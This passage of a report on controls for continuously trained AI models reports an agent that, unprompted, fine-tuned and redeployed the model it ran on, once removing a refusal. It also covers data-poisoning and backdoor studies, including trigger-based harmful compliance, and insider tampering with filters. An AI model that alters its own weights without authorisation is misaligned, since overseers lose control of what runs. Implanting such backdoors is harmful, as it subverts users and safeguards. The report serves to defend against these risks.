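Honest feedback may not drown out a few malicious contributions, even at a company with millions of users. In Hillel and colleagues' fake-news experiment, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when there were 10,000 clean examples to 100 poisoned ones. The researchers hypothesize that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while honest feedback is mostly about other things and so does little to counteract them.

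A much larger study had a similar result with documents instead of votes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tried to give each model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training.

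Training on 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

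The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that more closely resembles an update loop. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

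The experiments suggest that collecting more data does not by itself make a loop safe. A reviewer who reads a random sample of that data would be very unlikely to come across the few examples that matter. However, the experiments do not show that 250 malicious sessions could subvert Composer. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether complicated ones need more poisoned data. They also wrote the poisoned text themselves, whereas a user in a live loop can only react to what the model writes.

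### Does tampering survive later updates?

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The relationship was not simple, since one version faded sooner than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three versions to compare, the researchers decline to say what makes a backdoor last.

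Cursor's Tab model goes through 12 to 16 steps a day, so 1,700 steps would take it between three and a half and nearly five months. The comparison is rough, because a step can be much larger in one system than in another and the kind of training differs too. But a company shouldn't expect a day or two of ordinary updates to clean up a model.

Earlier studies don't settle whether backdoors survive continued training. According to Souly and colleagues, one group found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights. Another group found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but had implanted them after pretraining. None of these studies tracked a backdoor while a model trained on live users for months.

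Banerjee expects that later training might remove a loyalty implanted early, and that early tampering leaves more time for someone to discover it. Both points favour the defender when the attacker gets only one attempt. But an insider who still works at the company, or a user who still has an account, can repeat the tampering whenever its effect fades. Each repetition may leave another trace to find, provided that the company keeps logs and someone other than the insider reads them.

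Persistence also depends on what the attacker changed. A batch of poisoned data enters the loop once, and later updates may reduce its effect. An altered filter or reward setting stays in place and pushes the model the same way in every cycle, so further training strengthens its effect, and waiting for later updates to correct it would be the wrong response. I would therefore worry more about tampering with these settings than about poisoned data.

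### An agent that retrained and replaced its own model

In the examples so far, the person changing the model meant to do harm. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an agent that changed a model while doing routine maintenance.

Irregular set up a system with two copies of one open model, both of which loaded their weights from the same checkpoint. One ran an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language the researchers had made up. The other ran a coding agent whose job was to maintain the application. As expected, the application scored 0% on a set of kelp test queries.

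The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some evaluation tools, training software, the model's weights and tools for deploying a new model. It concluded that the model it shared with the application was causing the errors, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. From then on, the application and every future copy of the agent ran on weights that the agent had modified.

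Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models suggested fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Irregular showed that a model that keeps training after deployment could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. Deleting the source at that point would not remove the information from the model. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Both kinds of change spread to every service and agent that used the same checkpoint.

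The agent held all three roles from the supplier payment. As author it chose the training data, as approver it judged the new version good enough, and as operator it deployed that version. Training and deploying a model can each be legitimate engineering tasks, but Irregular warns that combining them can produce lasting changes "that were never separately authorized". Nobody had told the agent whether it could change the model.

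This was a controlled experiment, and the agent didn't have to get around any security. A human contractor with the same vague instructions and permissions might have made the same repair. The experiment is still good evidence about permissions, because companies do give coding agents broad access and ask them to fix things. Irregular recommends deciding whether changing the model is part of the agent's task, and controlling how the result is evaluated and approved. The simplest way to do this is to let the agent prepare a new checkpoint but have someone else decide whether to deploy it.

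The reviewer could be another AI system, but it shouldn't run on the same checkpoint as the agent. An update that removed a refusal from the agent would also remove it from a reviewer built on the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, and a company could do the same with its reviewers.

Blocking access to training software may not be enough either. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes an open model that edits its weights directly, without a training run. A company that watches only for training jobs would miss such an edit, so it also needs to restrict who and what can write to the stored weights.

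### The controls that IAPS and Banerjee recommend

Banerjee and Aarne call for multi-party authorisation, meaning that several people must approve the most sensitive changes. It covers new deployments, changes to datasets and updates to the filters. Banerjee's essay asks for sign-off from independent teams before any model is promoted, a record of approvals that nobody can alter, and regular audits, some by outsiders. Two signatures from the same small team would not meet the requirement for independent sign-off.

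The table compares their main recommendations with a loop like Composer's. The IAPS report describes the difficulties with checking and recording weights during training, and the other difficulties follow from the pace of the loop.

| What is exposed | Recommended control | Difficulty in a fast loop |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Several people authorise changes; storage prevents later edits; logs record every transformation | Data arrives all day, so people can approve the rules for collecting it but not each item |
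| Data filters | Several people authorise updates; staff plant known bad samples to check that the filters catch them | Engineers sometimes need to change a filter quickly to stop the model from exploiting it |
| Weights during training | Snapshots, with the data and settings behind each step | Storage needs are very large, and there is no stable version to check against |
| Weights in service | Regular checks against an approved copy, which signatures can support | The approved copy changes with every update |
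| Promotion | Independent teams sign off; a log records the tests, the approvers and the intended behaviour | A new decision is due every few hours |

Some of these controls have drawbacks. Dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams keeps any ordinary insider from understanding the whole pipeline well enough to evade it. But Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this division also slows the work, can make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who see everything.

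Approvers can't rely on even careful inspection of the data. The IAPS report describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. Someone therefore has to examine the resulting model too, and the report recommends automated tests at every checkpoint, including tests of the model's internal workings. These internal tests may find backdoors that questioning the model misses, although an attacker could design a backdoor to evade them.

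Banerjee thinks that the security measures, such as access limits, protected logs and shared authorisation, need little new research and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt them. Detecting a loyalty already in the weights is a much harder research problem. A company can already require a second person to approve changes to the reward or the filters.

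## Where an approval gate can stand in the loop

An approval gate is a point in the update loop that a change can't pass until a named person approves it or it passes an agreed test. In a loop like Composer's, a gate could go in six places: where data comes in, where engineers edit the rules of training, where a checkpoint goes into service, where its release widens from a few users to everyone, where the servers load the weights, and after release. People can't examine everything that passes through all six, so a company has to decide what they should review. It also has to make sure that whoever makes a change doesn't control the gate it must pass.

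### Admitting data

The person at this gate approves the rules that determine whose sessions may enter, how much one account may contribute, and which records the filter discards. She sees the rules, some statistics and a sample of the records. Software can then check each record against the rules almost instantly, for example by confirming that the user had turned Privacy Mode off, so the gate hardly slows the loop.

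It is harder to check whether a day's data is normal. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) examines 3,000 pipelines at Google, each a chain of programs that prepares data, trains models and deploys them. The data often changed substantially between retrainings. An alarm that responded to every such change would go off so often that engineers would soon ignore it.

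Poisoned examples will get through this gate if they look like ordinary feedback. A data or privacy team should control it, because the researchers who set the reward have an interest in which examples get in.

### Changing the reward, the filters or the training code

Here the approver reads text and can do the kind of arithmetic that revealed the drop in Tab's threshold. She can also ask engineers to train a trial copy of the model under the new rule and compare it with the current version.

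The review may take a day, but the loop can keep running under the old rule unless the repair is urgent. While Composer was learning to issue broken tool calls, for example, each cycle under the old filter could strengthen that behavior. A company could let any engineer on duty stop the loop and restore the last good checkpoint, but require a second person's approval before it restarts with a new filter. The company would lose some hours of improvement, but it could stop the damage without skipping the review.

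Reviewers will miss some side effects. Jackson and colleagues traced Composer's needless questions to a reward function that kept giving the model an incentive to avoid editing, however rarely it edited. A careful reviewer might have worked this out from the function, but it would have been easy to overlook.

The reviewer should come from outside the team that wrote the change and needs to understand reinforcement learning well enough to object. The gate also has to cover training runs already in progress. Composer 2's engineers could load new code into a run without stopping it, so they could bypass a rule that applied only to the company's code repository.

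### Promoting a checkpoint

Most people would expect a human to approve promotion, the decision to move a checkpoint into service. A five-hour cycle produces 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 checkpoints a day, or about 1,750 a year. If two reviewers each spend two hours on every checkpoint, review takes 4 × 4.8 ≈ 19 person-hours a day.

That would take three or four full-time employees, or eight or nine if two have to be on duty around the clock. Cursor could afford them, but the delay matters more. If the loop waits for the reviewers, each cycle takes seven hours instead of five, and updates fall from 4.8 a day to 3.4. If it doesn't wait, the old checkpoint keeps collecting data that is off-policy for the new one.

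The number of checkpoints could also grow, because Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A hundred tailored versions, each updated every five hours, would produce about 175,000 checkpoints a year.

A two-hour review is also unlikely to catch rare failures. At three minutes per session, two reviewers can read 80 sessions. If the new checkpoint does something harmful in one session in a thousand, they have about an 8% chance of seeing it. An automated test that runs 3,000 sessions has about a 95% chance of triggering the behaviour, but it will report a failure only if someone has programmed it to recognise that behaviour.

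Tests therefore have to judge most checkpoints, while people approve the tests, the pass marks and the training rules. Suppose engineers propose ten rule changes a week and two reviewers each spend an hour on every change. That comes to 20 person-hours a week, compared with 134 for reviewing every checkpoint, and the reviewers would be able to understand what they read.

Without a person reading sessions, the company may miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as an assistant that has started asking too many questions. Slow expert evaluations also don't fit into the cycle. People could thoroughly examine one checkpoint a week, without telling the training team in advance which one, but they would still see only about 3% of the versions that reach users.

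The training team can run the tests, but someone else should own them and set the pass marks. Even then, an automated gate makes statistical errors, which add up over hundreds of updates.

### Google's automated "blessing"

Google used automated promotion gates long before Composer. Xin and colleagues studied pipelines that Google's product teams had built with TensorFlow Extended (TFX) for jobs such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. The pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, and about 1% did so more than 100 times a day. Composer's pace of updates is therefore not new, although these models had narrower jobs.

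TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a gate in which a program called the Evaluator runs the new model and a baseline, such as the model now in service, on the same data. If the new model meets the developer's criteria, the Evaluator marks it as "blessed". Another program, the Pusher, checks this yes-or-no value before deploying the model. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* recommends a separate blessing to confirm that the model will run on the production servers.

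In the Evaluator's sample code, a model has to get at least half of its predictions right and be no less accurate than the latest blessed model. Developers can apply the criteria to slices of the data, such as trips that start at a particular hour, so that a model can't pass by improving on average while getting worse for a smaller group. The first model has no predecessor, so the Evaluator applies only the fixed minimum. A person should look closely at that model, since later ones have to match it.

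Requiring a blessing makes promotion depend on a test, but doesn't determine who controls the test. In the sample code, the criteria are in the same file as the lines that connect the training program to the Evaluator. An engineer who can edit that file can lower the pass mark for her own model, so to keep the duties separate, a company would have to put the criteria somewhere she can't change them.

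Many of Google's pipelines also ran without such a gate. Xin and colleagues found data and model validation in only about half of them, although every pipeline in the sample had deployed at least one model. Analysing and validating data and models took about 35% of all the computing, more than training did. Only one retraining in four led to a deployment, but the gates didn't necessarily block the other three, because some pipelines also limit how often they deploy.

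Those figures are from 2021. TensorFlow's *TFX 1.21.0 Release* shows that the software is still under development, but not how many of Google's teams rely on the gate today. Google Cloud's newer guide for customers, *Build a pipeline for continuous model training*, describes a similar routine in which new data starts a pipeline that trains a model, adds it to a registry, evaluates it and sends an email. The email can alert an approver, but it doesn't prevent deployment before she replies.

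### Widening from a few users to everyone

A company can give a new checkpoint to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's before widening the release. The approver at this gate sees how real users respond, including how often they undo the model's edits. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from a reinforcement-learning software project, suggests starting live training with users who have opted in to experiments with new models. Starting with volunteers is fairer to users, though volunteers may be more expert or more forgiving than other users.

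A small trial can measure common reactions but will usually miss rare faults. If a product has a million sessions a day and 1% of them use the new checkpoint, a five-hour trial covers about 2,100 sessions. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would have a 2% chance of appearing in that trial.

The trial also slows the loop. Composer needs billions of tokens from its current checkpoint in every cycle, and 1% of the traffic would supply them a hundred times more slowly. A small trial may be more practical if it runs only after a change to the reward, the filters or the training code, when a checkpoint is most likely to behave differently from the one before.

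The staff who run the service should decide whether a checkpoint passes this gate, using limits they set before the results came in. The training team wants its checkpoint to succeed and might explain away a bad result.

### Loading weights into the serving machines

By this stage, a person or a test has accepted a checkpoint, and the servers must load only that one. The approver is usually software that computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compares it with the accepted checkpoint's fingerprint. This takes seconds or minutes and detects a change to even one weight. The check doesn't measure quality, so a bad checkpoint that passed its tests will load normally.

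For Composer, the check should cover the model that the servers rebuild, since a correct upload of the changes doesn't guarantee a correct copy.

The operator should be able to load accepted weights but not train or accept weights. Fallah and colleagues' CLaaS service doesn't separate these duties, because the system that trains each new adapter also loads it directly into the running server.

### Reviewing after release

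Review after release adds no delay, and reviewers can see complaints, security reports and trends across many versions, such as the fall in Composer's editing. It works as a gate only if reviewers can withdraw a checkpoint without the consent of the team that made it.

Reviewers who act after a checkpoint is deployed will always be late, and a rollback doesn't repair the code that a faulty version has already written for users. At Composer's pace, about 34 new checkpoints come out during a week-long investigation, and many of them may inherit the fault. Restoring the old weights won't help for long if the reward or filter that caused the fault is still in place, so the reviewers also need the power to stop the loop.

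### Monolith, and updates every minute

ByteDance built a recommendation system that updates too fast for most of these gates. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a model that keeps training on users' clicks and likes after deployment. One group of servers trains its parameters, the equivalent of a language model's weights, and another uses them to make recommendations. The training servers send changes to the second group about once a minute, and these take effect immediately. The paper describes no approval step between the two groups.

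The system can work this fast because most of its parameters belong to a single user or item, such as a video. The training servers send only the entries that have changed since the last transfer. In the paper's example, 100,000 changed entries total about 400 megabytes, while a whole model is several terabytes. Parameters that everyone shares change more slowly, and ByteDance sends those once a day, when traffic is low.

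The model in service is therefore a mixture of parameters from different times, and that combination may never have existed on the training servers. An approver would have no single version to examine. ByteDance saves a copy of the training servers' parameters every day in case a server fails, but restoring that copy to undo an hour's updates would lose up to a day's learning.

Liu and colleagues also measured how the time between updates affects a model's performance. They simulated live training on a week of advertising data and scored how well the model ranked adverts that people clicked above those they didn't, on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Without live updates, the model scored about 79.4. It scored 79.66 with updates every five hours, 79.78 with updates every hour, and 79.80 with updates every half hour.

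The paper concludes that the interval should be as short as possible. But a five-hour interval already gave about two-thirds of the benefit, and shortening it from an hour to half an hour added almost nothing. On these figures, a company could spend an hour on checks and lose very little of the benefit, at least in advertising.

Monolith, ByteDance's recommendation system, is a poor precedent for updating a language model every minute. Most of its rapid changes affect recommendations for one user or one video, whereas a change to a language model's shared weights can affect every user. ByteDance updated Monolith's shared parameters only once a day, though it did so to save computing and bandwidth. ByteDance doesn't appear to have published a newer account, so its practice in 2026 is unclear.

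### When the weights change in the middle of a task

In agentic test-time training, an AI agent's weights change while it is working. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, to stop agents from going in circles on long tasks. Every five steps, the system takes some text from the task and trains the model to predict it. The text can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest response from its environment, or a summary of its progress. Nobody scores the agent's work during the task.

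Each task gets its own LoRA adapter on top of a shared frozen model, and the system resets the adapter when the task ends. A new version loads in under a tenth of a second. The researchers ran 140 simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps each in 28 minutes, which could produce up to 1,400 versions of the weights. Composer's loop would need more than nine months to produce that many.

The gains were modest. A model with 9 billion weights completed 55.7% of the household tasks, up from 50.7%, and one with 27 billion solved 62.7% of a set of software problems, up from 57.8%. The household tasks took 1.9 times as long to run. More frequent training wasn't better, since updating at every step instead of every fifth gained only 0.3 points.

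The method can also reinforce an agent's mistakes, because a stuck agent repeats itself, trains on the repeated text, and becomes more likely to write it again. Wang and colleagues therefore reduce the influence of repeated phrases. If a phrase has appeared *f* times in earlier training text, its tokens count for 1/(1 + *f*) as much as new ones, with a minimum of 0.05. On failed tasks, this kept the model's drift from the original below 0.5 on a standard measure of change in output probabilities, compared with above 2.0 without it.

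No updated version of the model lasts long enough for anyone to approve it. A company can still approve the frozen model, the training rule, the kinds of text the rule may use, and the reset at the end. It could also turn the researchers' drift measure into an automatic limit and stop any task that exceeds it.

The choice of text matters most for security, because an agent that trains on the web pages or files it reads is training on whatever a stranger put in them. Wang and colleagues measured whether the agent completed its tasks, which wouldn't show whether it had also become more willing to follow a harmful request.

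### Confining the learning to an adapter

Keeping all the learning in an adapter restores a boundary between the approved model and what it learns after deployment. Anyone with the right permission can get the approved model back by removing the adapter, but the adapter itself still needs approval.

The protection this gives depends on how long the adapter lasts. In Wang and colleagues' system, a bad update disappears when the task ends, but the effects of anything the agent did in the meantime remain. Fallah and colleagues keep training one adapter, so each version builds on the last. This brings back the problem of promoting a long series of checkpoints, although the files are smaller.

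An adapter's size is also a poor guide to its effect. A malicious adapter could presumably weaken a model's compliance with its rules as much as Fallah and colleagues' best method strengthened it. Later training also undid some of what their adapter had learned, and even with the best method, success on earlier scenarios fell an average of 4.2 points from its peak.

Giving each customer a separate adapter would limit the damage from one customer's data, but would create many more versions to test. The damage would no longer be confined to that customer if the company merged the adapter into the main model, or trained the next main model on conversations that the adapted model produced.

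### Keeping the weights frozen and learning in memory

The other approach is to leave the weights unchanged and store what the agent learns as text. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job*, using a memory product made by their employer, The Memory Company. The agent handled 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. After each conversation, it could write a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and look it up in later conversations.

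Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it received feedback only on whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7%.

The agent saw each task four times, so it might have been remembering the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time and that the rules also helped a different model. But on first attempts, agents with memory did little better than those without it, even though the memory already held lessons from other tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recurring problems than about new ones.

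Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. One version kept records of past attempts in its context, another trained an adapter, and a third did both. The table lists their results with those of the other 2026 papers.

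| Test | No learning | Adapter | Context or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules under attack (Fallah and colleagues) | 27.2% | 75.2% | 24.1% |
| Household tasks, learning from progress summaries (Wang and colleagues) | 50.7% | 54.3% | 49.3% |
| Tasks in four shared settings (Mirtaheri and colleagues) | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% |
| Banking tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 (Tablan and colleagues) | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

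Mirtaheri and colleagues got their best result, 51.6%, by combining context with adapter training, but this was only a little above context alone. Results also depend on the training method. The self-teaching method that did best for Fallah and colleagues gave Mirtaheri and colleagues a slightly worse result than no learning (27.1%).

The papers may disagree because their tasks differ. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' settings, an agent could remember how a repository or an application worked and avoid looking it up again. Fallah and colleagues' attacker kept changing its approach, so notes on old attacks were less useful. Memory may be better for facts and training for habits, though four small studies aren't enough to establish that. A company that wants its model to learn facts about a customer's systems can probably keep the weights frozen without losing much.

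However, an agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that changes to an agent's prompts, memory and control code take effect immediately. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' database tasks, the agent with past attempts in its context increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. On the last task of one run, it skipped the query in all 16 attempts, while the same model without that context ran one every time. After adapter training, the agent ran queries again. An approver who had tested only the frozen model would have had no warning that the agent would start skipping them.

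Memory also remains usable after the model that wrote it is replaced. When Mistral Large used rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Sonnet gained 6.6 points from Mistral's rules. A harmful rule could presumably carry over in the same way, so replacing the model wouldn't remove it. The feedback in Tablan and colleagues' tests was always correct, but a real customer might be mistaken or lying.

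People can at least vet a memory entry before any agent uses it. Tablan and colleagues' system holds new rules back until the conversation ends, then uses automated filters to reject malicious or low-value ones, without human review. The company could add a human reviewer at that point. The agent writes at most about one rule per conversation, so a reviewer who takes a minute on each could read all the rules from one 388-conversation experiment in six and a half hours. With millions of conversations a day, people would again have to approve the admission criteria and leave the individual entries to software.

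## Approving a range of changes in advance

People can't approve a new checkpoint every five hours, so they can instead approve in advance which kinds of change the company may make, which tests each new version must pass and what happens if it fails. Updates within these limits need no further approval. The idea resembles Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, and medical device regulators have worked it out in the most detail.

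### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A manufacturer usually has to apply again before making a significant change. This process suits an artificial hip better than software that could improve whenever it gets more data. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

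The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. The agency reissued it in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of the newer version (2025) matches the earlier text on the main points. One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. It gives too many false alarms, so the manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data. The plan for retraining has three parts.

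The **description of modifications** lists the changes. Here, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the original detects 95% and the margin is two percentage points, every later version must detect at least 93%. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the software, whether all hospitals will get the same version, and whether a person or a program will put each change into effect. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

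The **modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, evaluation and release, including what the manufacturer will tell users about the new version. The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The tests compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

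As an exception to that last rule, the manufacturer may repeat a failed test if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable, since test equipment sometimes breaks. But a team eager to release its update would be quick to blame the equipment, so someone else should decide whether the exception applies.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Two changes that are safe separately can cause trouble together, for instance if one makes the alarm less sensitive to brief shifts in blood pressure and the other adds a sensor that gives noisier readings.

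Under the FDA's plan, manufacturers still have to review and approve changes to a device's design through their own quality systems, so the plan removes only the regulator's decision on each change. If a company used the same approach for a five-hour loop and let software accept each checkpoint, it would also remove its own decision on each change.

### What falls outside a plan

In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor can predict that a patient will become unstable, which the original couldn't do. Doctors would probably welcome this function, but the manufacturer has to apply again before offering it because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

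A coding assistant needs the same rule. If an update makes it much better at finding security flaws, most benchmarks would record an improvement, but the assistant would also be more useful to attackers. The people who approved the limits hadn't considered that ability, so the company should stop and ask them.

A change listed in the plan can also fall outside the advance approval if the manufacturer doesn't carry it out the way the plan describes. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. A team running an update loop could break its plan in the same way by replacing a test that had become inconvenient.

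The device must also keep its intended use. An app that helps doctors assess skin lesions may move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, but the manufacturer can't start offering it directly to patients.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device may be adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can ask a court to stop its sale or seize it.

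### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public records for 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers considered the low uptake a missed opportunity but couldn't identify the reason for it.

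Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated under a plan approved in advance. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developers also checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

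Fibresolve was a locked model both before and after the update. No authorised device appears to learn continuously. When the FDA published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as locked. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising medical AI, still describes them as generally locked after authorisation, when the number of authorised devices had passed 1,500.

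The FDA hasn't ruled out continuous learning. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff confirmed that the guidance covers models that update automatically, and advised setting clear boundaries on those updates. They said the guidance also applies to generative AI, though it contains no specific advice for such models. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device.

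The FDA's experience supports approving a few retrainings in advance, each with a proper evaluation, but it doesn't show that advance approval works for a language model with 1,750 updates a year.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and AI for screening job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

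Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act, unlike the FDA's guidance, doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A description such as "The model may learn from users to improve its answers" would cover almost anything. An assessor could check a model against a more specific one, such as "The model may retrain monthly on reviewed examples, with an error rate no higher than 4%."

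The Act also lets providers carry out their own conformity assessments for many high-risk uses, including recruitment, so the same company can set the limits and approve them. AI in medical devices more often needs an outside assessor.

Under the timetable adopted in 2024, these rules apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Most coding assistants aren't high-risk systems, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

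### Regulators that want the model to stay fixed

Some regulators avoid the problem by requiring models to stop learning before use. The European Commission's draft Annex 22, open for comment from July to October 2025, would add AI to the EU's rules for manufacturing medicines. It covers models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers shouldn't use continuously learning models, generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

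A drug manufacturer has to show that its process is in the same condition as when the company validated it. If a model that inspects vials changed overnight, the manufacturer couldn't be sure that yesterday's test results applied to today's vials.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes a related distinction between "learned" AI, which has finished training before it goes into service, and "learning" AI, which continues to train in operation. Engineers can check a learned system before it flies and treat each later version as a new design, but they would have to keep checking a learning system throughout its service. The roadmap describes the agency's approach and isn't binding, so it neither certifies nor bans learning systems. China's and Japan's medical regulators also tend to approve locked algorithms, according to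 *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

These positions are sensible where a mistake could kill someone and an improvement can wait. The same review objects that locking a model gives up some of AI's advantages, and that a lengthy new application can delay a correction the model needs. Composer's developers would lose the frequent on-policy updates their method relies on. Each Composer checkpoint counts as learned AI under the aviation agency's definitions, because its weights stay fixed while it is in use. But the case for trusting learned AI depends on someone having time to check each version properly.

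### Certifying a region of weights

The limits described so far are tests that a new version has to pass. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) looks for a region of possible weights and tries to prove in advance that every version inside it meets a chosen standard. A company could then make any update that stayed inside the region.

In their notation, a region *T* is acceptable if every set of weights θ′ inside it satisfies:

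E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, φ measures the model's error, and δ is the largest average error allowed. E is the average over the kind of inputs the model was originally trained to handle.

As a toy example, a filter gives each message the score 2a − b, where a and b are features of the message, and blocks the message if the score is above zero. A harmful message with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 1, so the filter blocks it. If an update can move each weight, 2 and −1, up or down by as much as 0.4, the lowest possible score is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, so the filter still blocks the message after any update within those limits. If each weight could move by 0.6, the score could fall to 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, and some updates would let the message through.

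The researchers do the same calculation for whole networks. Each weight gets a range around its current value, and a program goes layer by layer to find the worst output that any combination of weights in those ranges could produce. An optimiser widens the ranges while trying to keep the worst output acceptable, and a final check certifies the result. During later training, any weight that moves outside its range is reset to the nearest edge.

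The certificate also has to allow for luck in the choice of test examples. For accuracy, one of the paper's formulas subtracts √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) from the worst-case accuracy on the examples, where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance, this lowers a worst-case accuracy of 90% by 3.9 percentage points, to a certified figure of about 86%.

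The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data or the training method. Even an insider who chose all the data couldn't push the model below the certified standard, as long as someone else controlled the approved ranges. The guarantee is therefore much stronger than a drift bound, which only limits how far the model has moved.

But the experiments certified only tiny networks or small parts of larger ones. Most of the work on certifying a complete network used a handwritten-digit recogniser with two small convolutional layers, a final layer and at most tens of thousands of weights. For a larger image model, the researchers certified only a small classifier at the end. Their language experiments kept commercial language models frozen and certified a single layer that sorted the models' numerical summaries of text into categories such as hateful and not hateful. Such a layer has a few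 thousand weights, compared with about a trillion in Composer 2.

More computing power alone wouldn't close this gap. The worst-case estimates become looser as a network gets deeper, so the method may have to allow almost no change to the early layers to certify anything useful. When there is a series of new tasks, the basic method also keeps only the region that is safe for every earlier task, which leaves less room to learn each time.

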